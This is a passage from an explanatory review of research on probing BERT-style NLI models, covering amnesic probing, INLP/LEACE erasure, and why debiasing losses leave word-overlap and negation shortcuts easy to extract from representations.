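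Random guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers trained the same network on all of MultiNLI with random initial word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random initial vectors, holding tense constant made little difference to the probe.

The researchers identified tense automatically, and their labels matched the existing ones in only 89% of cases, so some sentences in other tenses probably remained in the "past tense" data. Their synthetic experiment avoids this problem. The premise and hypothesis were strings of letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings, regardless of the label. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Its accuracy fell as they made the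 representation smaller, so models may retain information they do not need partly because they have spare capacity.

None of these models was a transformer, as BERT is, but the results still show that a probe can succeed on a property the task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

### Erasing a property to test its use

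Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced amnesic probing, which tests more directly whether a model uses a property. They erase the property from the model's representation and check whether the model gets worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* studied the smaller version of BERT and its ability to predict words.

They erased properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In the simplest case, the method trains a linear probe and scales its weights to a vector a of length one. It then replaces each representation z with z − (a·z)a, which removes the component along a, so that probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so the method trains a new one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

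Removing directions can do damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal, a high figure because the word it had to predict was in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
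| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Linear probes can easily read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, yet erasing them there did not harm word prediction. The model may use them in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a model need not use what a probe can extract. When the researchers instead hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's pretraining, erasing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

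The results for the other two properties show a weakness of the method. To erase grammatical relations such as subject and object, INLP removed 738 directions from a space of 768. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions also reduced it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues then added the correct grammatical relations back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure must have destroyed other information.

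### More precise erasure

Later methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of all other examples. LEACE also removes about one direction per class, and it provably removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict the property.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared both methods with INLP on BERT. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after erasing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

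| Method | Grammatical relations | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than erasing the property did in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the newer methods, random removal made almost no difference and erasure still lowered accuracy. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than INLP suggested. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points with the newer methods, compared with 85 with INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back, accuracy rose to about 97% with both newer methods, which suggests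 that these methods had removed little else of importance.

These methods give a fairer test of whether a model uses a property, but only for information that a linear probe can read. This limit matters less at the last layer of an NLI model, because the final classifier is also linear. If a property is erased from an earlier layer, the rest of the network may reconstruct it. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Other causal methods intervene on components such as attention heads instead of the representation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still advise caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

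Erasing a property from a model's representations also removes correlated information encoded along the same directions. If accuracy falls after researchers erase negation, for example, the model may have lost a shortcut, information it needed for valid inference, or both.

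## Does debiasing remove the shortcut from the representation?

The standard debiasing losses do not remove the shortcut from the representation. Mendelson and Belinkov used a linear probe to detect word overlap and negation in every debiased version of BERT they tested, usually more easily than in a baseline BERT fine-tuned in the ordinary way. They conclude that the more a model is pushed towards unbiased predictions, "the more bias is actually encoded in its inner representations".

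There is good evidence that shortcuts are easier to extract from debiased models than from baselines. It is less clear that stronger debiasing makes them even easier to extract.

### Models and probing sets

Mendelson and Belinkov used the smaller BERT for all their main models and trained them on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset of about 180,000 pairs, each made up of a claim and some evidence. The model classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. The task resembles NLI, and the dataset has a similar flaw, because claims containing negation are often labelled "refutes".

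They combined three losses (debiased focal loss, product of experts and confidence regularisation) with four kinds of bias-only model: one that used overlap features, one that saw only the hypothesis, a BERT trained on a small subset of the data and a TinyBERT. Some combinations did not converge, and each comparison covers six to eight debiased models. Results are averaged over five random seeds. For reference, they also probed a BERT with random weights and a pretrained BERT without fine-tuning.

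They probed for three properties:

- **Negation:** the hypothesis, or the claim in FEVER, contains at least one of 27 negation words, such as "no", "nobody", "never" or a word ending in "n't".
- **Overlap:** every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, in any order.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

They left out McCoy and colleagues' constituent rule because too few MultiNLI pairs fit it. As in the overlap example above, half the pairs in each probing set have the property. The table gives the number of training pairs for the probe.

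| Property | SNLI | MultiNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25,104 | 126,232 | 19,874 |
| Overlap | 35,388 | 18,542 | not tested |
| Subsequence | 4,438 | 5,432 | not tested |

The test sets are much smaller than the training sets. The one for subsequences in MultiNLI has 154 pairs, so a single pair changes the probe's accuracy by 0.65 points. Compression is more reliable than accuracy here because it uses the thousands of training pairs. The negation property is crude, since it ignores double negatives and any negation in the premise.

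Mendelson and Belinkov measured robustness with challenge sets for each property. For overlap and subsequence, they used the non-entailed HANS pairs on which each rule fails. For negation, they used the hard subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI, along with FEVER-Symmetric, on which a classifier that sees only the claim cannot do better than guessing.

### Compression before and after debiasing

Higher compression means that the property is easier to extract. The ranges below cover all the debiased models in each comparison.

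| Property and data | Compression: pretrained | Baseline | Debiased | Challenge-set accuracy: baseline | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 38.9% | 53.2–75.3% |
| Subsequence, MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 | 6.5% | 13.2–57.6% |
| Negation, MultiNLI | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 | 76.7% | 75.6–77.8% |
| Overlap, SNLI | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 | 48.4% | 55.7–70.8% |
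| Subsequence, SNLI | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 | 2.4% | 6.9–21.0% |
| Negation, SNLI | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 | 80.5% | 80.1–82.9% |
| Negation, FEVER | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 | 56.0% | 56.2–62.2% |

Compression rose in 46 of the 50 comparisons between a debiased model and its baseline. These comparisons are far from independent, because many of the models appear in several rows. If debiasing had removed the shortcut, compression would have fallen towards the random model's value, which is between 1.4 and 1.5 in every row, but it never came close to that value.

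The clearest case is overlap in MultiNLI, where all eight debiased models had higher compression than the baseline and did better on HANS:

| Loss | Bias-only model | Training | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | none | – | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Focal loss | overlap features | end to end | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Product of experts | overlap features | end to end | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
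| Confidence regularisation | BERT trained on a subset | two stages | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Focal loss | BERT trained on a subset | two stages | 4.1 | 92.2% | 57.1% |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | two stages | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | end to end | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | two stages | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | end to end | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |

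The baseline's HANS score varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so the size of each gain is uncertain. Its compression varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and most of the increases in compression are several times larger than that.

*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) sorted pairs into seven bins by word overlap and tested three debiasing methods on BERT and RoBERTa. The methods improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, which is also the feature Mendelson and Belinkov probed for. They did not help with the reverse bias, in which models treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov's probe does not test for that bias.

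The four exceptions are all on SNLI. With confidence regularisation, compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for overlap and from 5.4 to 4.4 for subsequence. With focal loss and a TinyBERT trained beforehand, it fell to 4.1 and 4.5 respectively. Both models still did better than the baseline on HANS, so robustness can improve without a rise in extractability. For overlap, four of the five increases on SNLI are only 0.3 or 0.4, about as large as the variation between seeds. The fifth, with focal loss and overlap features, is clearly larger and brings compression to 5.8.

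The increases for negation are large on SNLI and small elsewhere. On FEVER, four of the seven debiased models are within 0.1 of the baseline. On MultiNLI, all seven have higher compression, but three score slightly below the baseline on the hard subset. Debiasing can therefore make a shortcut easier to extract without making predictions more robust.

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, found a related behavioural problem. They trained BERT on MultiNLI with focal loss against two weak bias-only models, one trained on 2,000 examples and the other with two layers. Overall HANS accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.1% and 67.8%. But on entailed pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, where the negation shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 74.8% and 72.4%. Debiasing can therefore weaken one shortcut's effect on predictions while making errors from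 another more common.

Making negation easier to extract isn't necessarily bad, because a model needs information about negation to make valid inferences. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge this, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) focuses on the difference between shortcut features that a model needs for inference and those it doesn't.

### How much comes from ordinary fine-tuning

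Much of the shortcut information becomes extractable without debiasing. On MultiNLI, a probe on the pretrained model detected negation with 52.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 85.2% on the baseline and between 86.1% and 88.4% on the debiased models.

Because compression is a ratio, the same reduction in bits raises it more when the total is already low. Converting the values back into bits gives a better comparison. For overlap in MultiNLI, sending the labels takes about 9,800 bits with the pretrained model, 5,800 with the baseline, and 3,800 with the debiased model that has the highest compression. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore reduces the total by about 4,000 bits, and debiasing reduces it by at most another 2,000.

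The same calculation gives ordinary fine-tuning an even larger share of the total saving in nearly all the other rows, up to almost nine tenths on FEVER. If the published ratios are all too high by the same factor, as the values for the random model suggest, these shares stay the same.

Debiasing did not remove the shortcut from the representations of Mendelson and Belinkov's models. Training on biased data had already made the shortcut easier to extract, and debiasing usually made it easier still, though by a smaller amount.

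### Are shortcuts more extractable from more robust models?

If stronger debiasing makes shortcuts more extractable, compression should be highest in the models that improve most on the challenge sets. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated the correlation between compression and improvement across the debiased models in each comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean the models fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

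They report no significance tests, so the p-values below come from a standard two-sided t-test on their correlations. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the two quantities were unrelated.

| Property and data | Debiased models | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.08 |
| Negation, MultiNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.58 |
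| Negation, FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.53 |
| Overlap, SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.051 |
| Overlap, MultiNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.38 |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.10 |
| Subsequence, MultiNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.10 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. With so few models, only a very strong correlation would be significant. The threshold is 0.81 for six models, 0.75 for seven and 0.71 for eight, so the results don't rule out a real relation.

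Fisher's method for averaging correlations gives about 0.50 for all seven (p = 0.003), but it assumes that they are independent, and the overlap and subsequence results come from the same models. Without the subsequence results, the average is about 0.42 and the p-value is just under 0.05. This still overstates the evidence, because the negation and overlap comparisons also share some models.

On MultiNLI, the correlation for overlap depends heavily on one model. Confidence regularisation produced the third-highest compression for overlap (4.6) but the lowest HANS accuracy of any debiased model (53.2%). Leaving it out and recalculating from the rounded averages raises the correlation from 0.36 to about 0.7. The negative correlation for negation on MultiNLI means little because the debiased models differ by only 2.2 points on the hard subset and 0.25 in compression.

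Comparing models trained with the same debiasing method avoids differences between losses. Mendelson and Belinkov trained models on MultiNLI with debiased focal loss and increased its exponent γ from 1 to 4. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequence.

This is better evidence that stronger debiasing makes the shortcut more extractable, because the researchers varied the strength of debiasing while keeping the method the same. But they tested only one loss, one dataset and two closely related properties. They report how compression changed with γ, not whether accuracy on HANS also kept rising. A larger γ gives less weight in training to examples the shortcut solves, which doesn't necessarily make the model more robust.

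### Does other information also become more extractable?

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether debiasing makes the representation easier to read in general. They took nine probes for other linguistic properties from SentEval, a standard collection of tests for sentence representations, and applied them to the baseline and the eight debiased models trained on MultiNLI.

| Property | Pretrained | Baseline | Debiased, average |
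|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped neighbouring words | 2.41 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Swapped clauses | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Number of the object | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Number of the subject | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Replaced noun or verb | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Tense | 3.05 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| Sentence length | 2.19 | 1.49 | 2.24 |
| Top-level phrase structure | 2.82 | 2.41 | 2.47 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.56 |

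Ordinary fine-tuning made most of these properties harder to extract, although it had made the shortcuts easier to extract. Debiasing then raised compression slightly, by at most 0.14 for every property except sentence length, where the baseline's value has a standard deviation of 1.2. Mendelson and Belinkov describe the differences as generally within the variation they observed.

For overlap in MultiNLI, compression increased by between 0.4 and 1.7, so a general improvement in readability can't explain most of the increase. The comparison is less clear for negation, because compression for the subject's grammatical number rose by about 7%, as much as the smallest increase for negation in MultiNLI.

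### Could the probe be reading the label?

A probe could also succeed without detecting the shortcut itself. Fine-tuning trains the representation to separate the three labels, and overlap often occurs with entailment. A probe that predicted overlap whenever a vector looked like an entailment would therefore often be right.

The label could account for much of the baseline probe's success, but probably not all of it. By McCoy and colleagues' count, 89% of MultiNLI pairs with full overlap are entailments, compared with about a third of pairs in general. As a rough calculation, a probe that used only the label would be right on about 89% of the overlapping pairs in a balanced probing set and 67% of the others, or 78% overall. The probe on the baseline scored 88.8%. The 78% estimate is uncertain because Mendelson and Belinkov's program found 9,271 overlapping pairs in the training data, while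 McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419. The two groups must have matched words differently, and the share of entailments may differ too.

A reviewer suggested probing examples of one label at a time. Mendelson and Belinkov say in a footnote that they tried this and saw no different trends, but they give no figures. When every pair in a probing set has the same true label, that label cannot help the probe, but the model's predicted label still can, because the model makes mistakes. For example, the baseline wrongly predicts entailment for non-entailed pairs more often when their words overlap, and a probe could use those errors.

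The probe's use of the label is also a poor explanation for the increase in compression after debiasing. A debiased model relies less on overlap than the baseline does, so its predicted label should contain less information about overlap. A probe that used only the label should then do worse on debiased models, but compression usually rose. The objection therefore applies more to the difference between the pretrained model and the baseline, where training on the labels could have helped the probe.

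### Replications

In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) followed Mendelson and Belinkov's probing procedure. They also used the smaller BERT and the same three datasets, but used a TinyBERT as the bias-only model for every debiased model. They tested each of reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation on seven combinations of property and dataset. Compression was higher than the baseline's in all 21 comparisons, although some differences were tiny.

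This time the increases included confidence regularisation on SNLI, which had been an exception in the original study. For overlap, Lyu and colleagues report a rise from 4.39 to 5.20, while Mendelson and Belinkov found a fall from 4.6 to 4.2. The difference may be due to the change of bias-only model, since Mendelson and Belinkov had used a BERT trained on 3,000 SNLI examples.

The replication also addresses a possible confound, the number of training passes. Mendelson and Belinkov trained their models with confidence regularisation for five passes over the data and those with the other losses for three. Lyu and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy changes during training, so this difference could matter. They trained all their models for five passes, and debiasing still raised compression. However, they refer readers to Mendelson and Belinkov's code for the probing, so any error in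 that code may affect both studies.

Their results for MultiNLI include a new method, debiasing contrastive learning:

| Method | Compression: overlap | Subsequence | Negation | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 61.2% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 66.2% | 82.6% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 67.3% | 81.6% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 64.9% | 84.2% |
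| Debiasing contrastive learning | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 68.3% | 84.2% |

Confidence regularisation again had high compression and the smallest gain on HANS among the debiased models. The finding that debiasing generally makes shortcuts more extractable is therefore better supported than the idea that the most robust models have the most extractable shortcuts.

Unlike the standard losses, debiasing contrastive learning adds a term that acts directly on the representations. It pulls each example's representation toward those of the least similar examples with the same label, chosen from examples on which the bias-only model was confident and wrong. It also pushes the representation away from those of examples that have different labels but are most similar according to the bias-only model. Sharing a shortcut then no longer brings two examples' representations close together.

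With Lyu and colleagues' method, compression was lower than the baseline's on all seven combinations of property and dataset, so robustness does not require high extractability. But the shortcut remains partly readable, since the probe still detected overlap in MultiNLI with 85.4% accuracy, down from 88.8%. The method beat a product of experts on HANS by only one point, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Lyu and colleagues also used the settings that gave the best HANS scores in their tests, which may make the method look better than it is.

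Later work supports the behavioural part of the original finding. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MultiNLI with a product of experts and raised its HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, averaged over three seeds. RoBERTa improved less, from 74.5% to 78.0%.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), which studies social bias, cites the probing result and describes it as an increase in biased information. This overstates the result, because probing measured only how easily the information can be extracted.

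Results for gender and race differ from those for NLI. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used the same type of probe to measure how easily gender can be extracted from a model. They found that this measure indicated successful debiasing better than a standard one based on associations between word vectors, and that it could expose superficial debiasing.

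In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) used a version of debiased focal loss to reduce racial bias in sentiment classification and gender bias in occupation classification. Their auxiliary classifier reads the main model's representation and predicts whether the main model will answer correctly. Training then gives less weight to examples where that prediction is easy. In their analysis, the method reduced demographic information in the representation, even though training used no demographic labels. Reweighting examples can therefore make one kind of information harder to extract, although in NLI the same family of losses usually made the shortcut easier to extract.

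## Why does the shortcut feature remain after debiasing?

Some shortcut features remain because a model needs them to do the task properly. For example, even a perfect NLI model has to process negation words such as "not" to determine whether a hypothesis denies its premise. Joshi, Pan and He make this argument in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* and use it to explain Mendelson and Belinkov's probing results.

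The argument explains fairly well why debiased models still encode negation and overlap, but not why both features are usually easier to decode from these models than from the baseline. That may be because a model has to detect a shortcut in order to be less confident on examples that contain it.

### Necessary and irrelevant features

A feature can be associated with a label because of how people collected the data. In a sentiment dataset, for example, the title "Titanic" may occur mostly in positive reviews because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films. Replacing the title would not change the reviewer's opinion. A feature can also affect the label itself, as "not" does. Both are true of negation, which changes a sentence's meaning and which crowdworkers overused when writing contradictions.

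To separate these cases, Joshi and colleagues borrow two quantities from the study of causation. Let Y(X = x) be the label an example would have if someone set feature X to x and left the rest of the text alone. For a label y, averaged over contexts:

necessity = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y, given X = x and Y = y )

sufficiency = P( Y(X = x) = y, given X ≠ x and Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity is how often changing a feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Strictly, any feature with a sufficiency below one is spurious. Joshi and colleagues admit that this probably includes every feature in natural language, so in practice they use the term for features with low sufficiency. Such a feature is necessary if its probability of necessity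 is high and irrelevant if that probability is low.

The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Deleting "not" would change the label, so the word is necessary here. It isn't sufficient for contradiction in general, because "The door is closed" entails "The door is not open". Necessity also depends on context. "The woman was happy" contradicts "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" because of "angrily", and the label would stay the same without "not".

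For word overlap, they start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and change one word of the hypothesis at a time:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor (every word is in the premise) | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment |

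A random replacement probably won't preserve the meaning, so breaking the overlap usually changes the label. Overlap is therefore necessary by this definition. It isn't sufficient, because "The doctor paid the actor" also uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it.

Joshi and colleagues also estimated necessity from 20 random examples. They used RoBERTa-large to replace the relevant words, then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples are enough to distinguish negation and overlap from punctuation, but too few to rank negation against overlap.

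The case for overlap is weaker than the case for negation. Reducing overlap requires changing a word, which usually changes the meaning too. But in the last row of the table, the hypothesis still follows even though "An" is not in the premise. The label depends on whether the two sentences agree in content, and overlap mostly accompanies that agreement. An NLI model has to compare the words of the two sentences, which probably makes overlap easy to read from its representation, but it doesn't need overlap itself.

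### The synthetic test

A model that handles "not" correctly has to combine it with other words. A probe can still detect "not" in the resulting representation of "not good". Joshi and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data, where they could control how strongly a feature predicted the label.

Each input was a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000 integers, and the shortcut feature was the presence of the symbol 2. In the equality task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols were the same, whether or not the sequence contained a 2. In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, the label was 1 if either the first two symbols were the same or the sequence contained a 2, but not both.

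| First two symbols | Contains a 2 | Equality task | XOR task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | No | 1 | 1 |
| Same | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Different | No | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Yes | 0 | 1 |

In the XOR task, adding or removing a 2 always flips the label, so the feature is fully necessary. For each task, the researchers generated datasets ranging from ones in which the 2 strongly predicted the label to ones in which it was independent of the label. They trained a small recurrent network on each dataset and used a linear probe to detect the 2 from its last layer.

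In the equality task, the 2 became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened. In the XOR task, it stayed easy to extract at every correlation strength, even when it carried no information about the label by itself. Breaking the correlation between a feature and the label therefore doesn't make a network drop the feature if the task requires it.

The XOR result was not guaranteed, because the last layer only has to separate the labels. Two units would be enough, one active when the symbols match and there is no 2, and the other active when they differ and there is a 2. Their sum gives the label. But both units are inactive when the symbols match and there is a 2, and also when they differ and there is no 2, so a probe would have to guess in half of the cases. The network must therefore compute the feature at some stage, but need not keep it readable by a linear probe in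 the last layer. The trained networks kept it readable anyway, which agrees with Ravichander and colleagues' evidence that models with spare capacity retain information they could discard.

### The test on RoBERTa

Joshi and colleagues made the same comparison with RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI. For the irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, so that a quarter of all examples had it and 90% of those were neutral. The necessary features were overlap and negation. They tested subsampling, a product of experts, debiased focal loss and Group-DRO, which concentrates training on the group of examples the model currently performs worst on. The table shows compression, with the probe's accuracy in brackets.

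| Method | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.5 (90.5%) | 2.6 (86.7%) | 47.6 (100%) |
| Subsampling | 3.6 (91.5%) | 2.6 (87.8%) | 10.2 (97.7%) |
| Product of experts | 4.2 (91.3%) | 2.8 (88.9%) | 42.9 (99.9%) |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 (88.3%) | 2.9 (89.2%) | 48.5 (100%) |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 (91.5%) | 2.8 (89.8%) | 14.7 (100%) |

No method made overlap or negation harder to extract, as the necessity account predicts. The table does not report the variation between runs, so small changes, such as from 3.5 to 3.6, may be noise.

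The results for "!!" with subsampling and Group-DRO fit the account. Both methods made the irrelevant feature less prominent but did not remove it. After subsampling, sending a label took about 0.10 bits instead of 0.02, still much less than for overlap, and the probe was right 97.7% of the time.

Under this account, focal loss should have made the "!!" harder to extract, but compression rose from 47.6 to 48.5. The increase is probably not meaningful, because both values are close to the maximum. In Mendelson and Belinkov's procedure, the first 2% of the labels take one bit each to encode, so compression cannot exceed 50 even if all later labels take no bits. With the product of experts, compression was only slightly lower, at 42.9.

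Focal loss may have reversed the association between "!!" and neutral instead of removing it. Suppose the bias-only model's only input is the "!!", and it gives neutral a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, which matches the data. With γ = 2, a neutral pair with "!!" gets a weight of 0.01, and a pair with another label gets about 0.9. Out of 100 pairs with "!!", the 90 neutral ones then have a total weight of 0.9, and the other ten have about 9. In the weighted data, only about 9% of the pairs with "!!" are neutral. The "!!" is now evidence against neutral, so encoding it still helps the model predict the label.

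This would not explain the result for the product of experts, which should leave no such reason if the bias-only probabilities are accurate. The two methods that worked on "!!" use the feature directly to sort the examples, while the two that failed depend on a bias-only model. Those two may have failed because their losses don't break the correlation well enough, rather than because of the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features.

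### Why would the feature become easier to read?

If a model needs a feature, that explains why the feature remains, but it doesn't obviously explain why the feature would become more extractable than in the baseline. In the XOR task, extractability was high throughout, regardless of the strength of the correlation. In RoBERTa-large, subsampling barely changed the extractability of overlap and negation, while the other three methods produced clearer increases.

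Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing works for necessary features by giving a model more practice with rare combinations, such as double negation. A model that learns those combinations might also represent their parts more clearly.

One of their experiments shows that pairs with high and low word overlap require different skills. They trained RoBERTa-large only on MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, with the three labels equally common. The model did badly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially entailments. When they split the data by "!!" instead, the choice of training group made little difference. An entailment with high overlap may depend on a synonym, as in "the whole week" and "the entire week", while one with low overlap may depend on world knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold.

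However, models that handle rare combinations better should also do better on HANS. Confidence regularisation doesn't fit this pattern, because on MultiNLI it led to high compression for overlap but the smallest gains on HANS.

### Recognising the shortcut in order to correct for it

The clearest argument that a model must recognise a feature to correct for it comes from research on fairness in image classification. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to predict an attribute of a face, such as whether the person is smiling. They added a penalty that pushed the network towards demographic parity, which means giving a positive answer equally often for two groups, such as men and women. The penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average scores, multiplied by a factor λ.

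They trained networks with twelve values of λ for each of 72 pairs of target and protected attributes, then used a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the last layer. For 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to do better as λ increased, and the trend was statistically significant for 62. When the target was the dataset's "attractive" label and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

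Suppose one group has more positive labels in the training data. A network that does not explicitly represent the group will still score its members higher, because other visible features correlate with membership. To equalise the rates, the network can lower that group's scores or raise the other's, and it has to tell the groups apart to do either.

Lohaus and colleagues also built such a correction openly. They gave a network one output f for the target and another output g for the protected attribute, then combined them as

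F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

and chose a₁ and a₂ so that the combined classifier met the parity condition. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same representation, so F is too, and it fits into a single ordinary final classifier. They show cases in which the decisions of a network trained with the penalty closely match those of F. A final classifier can thus contain a correction for a group without any visible component that detects the group.

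In NLI, this argument applies most directly to Utama and colleagues' confidence regularisation. In the earlier two-label example, suppose the teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.95 for each of two entailment pairs. One pair has full overlap and b = 0.9, so its target is about 0.57. The bias-only model has no useful information about the other pair, so b = 0.5 and the target is about 0.81. The true label and the teacher's prediction are the same for both pairs, so the targets differ only because the bias-only model's predictions differ. A main model can match both targets only if it represents something that distinguishes the pairs, such as overlap.

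Lyu and colleagues come close to this explanation for NLI. They argue that the standard methods do better on challenge sets by "adjusting the conditional probability of labels given biased features", without reducing the features themselves. A model can make that adjustment only if it has access to the features. Unlike Lohaus and colleagues, they don't argue that stronger correction requires better recognition of the features.

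If recognition causes the increase, confidence regularisation should raise compression more than the other losses, because its targets depend explicitly on the shortcut. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, it had the highest compression of the three standard losses in all seven combinations of property and dataset, although some of the gaps were within the variation between runs. Mendelson and Belinkov's results are mixed. For negation, their model with confidence regularisation had the highest compression of the seven models on MultiNLI but only the sixth highest on FEVER. For overlap and subsequence on SNLI, its compression was below the baseline's.

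The studies may disagree because they used different bias-only models. The targets depend on overlap only to the extent that the bias-only model's predictions do. Lyu and colleagues' TinyBERT probably followed the overlap rule closely, as Sanh and colleagues' did, while the BERT models that Mendelson and Belinkov trained on small subsets may have picked up other cues. This is a guess, because neither study reports how closely the bias-only predictions followed overlap or negation.

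The recognition account explains why confidence regularisation can make overlap very easy to decode while improving HANS scores only a little. A model can learn to make less confident predictions on overlapping pairs without learning to label them correctly. The account is less convincing for reweighting and focal loss, which change an example's weight but not its target. For focal loss, a reversed association like the one calculated for "!!" could contribute. Mendelson and Belinkov found that compression rose with γ, and a larger γ would strengthen the reversal. But their model with the highest compression for overlap on MultiNLI used γ = 1, where the weights roughly cancel the association if the bias-only probabilities are accurate. An overconfident bias-only model could still cause a reversal at γ = 1.

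There is also a limit to how far the fairness results apply to NLI. A parity penalty requires equal rates of positive answers even when the true rates differ, which forces the network to compensate. None of the NLI losses has such a requirement. And Orgad and Belinkov's BLIND, which uses a form of focal loss, reduced the demographic information in the representation.

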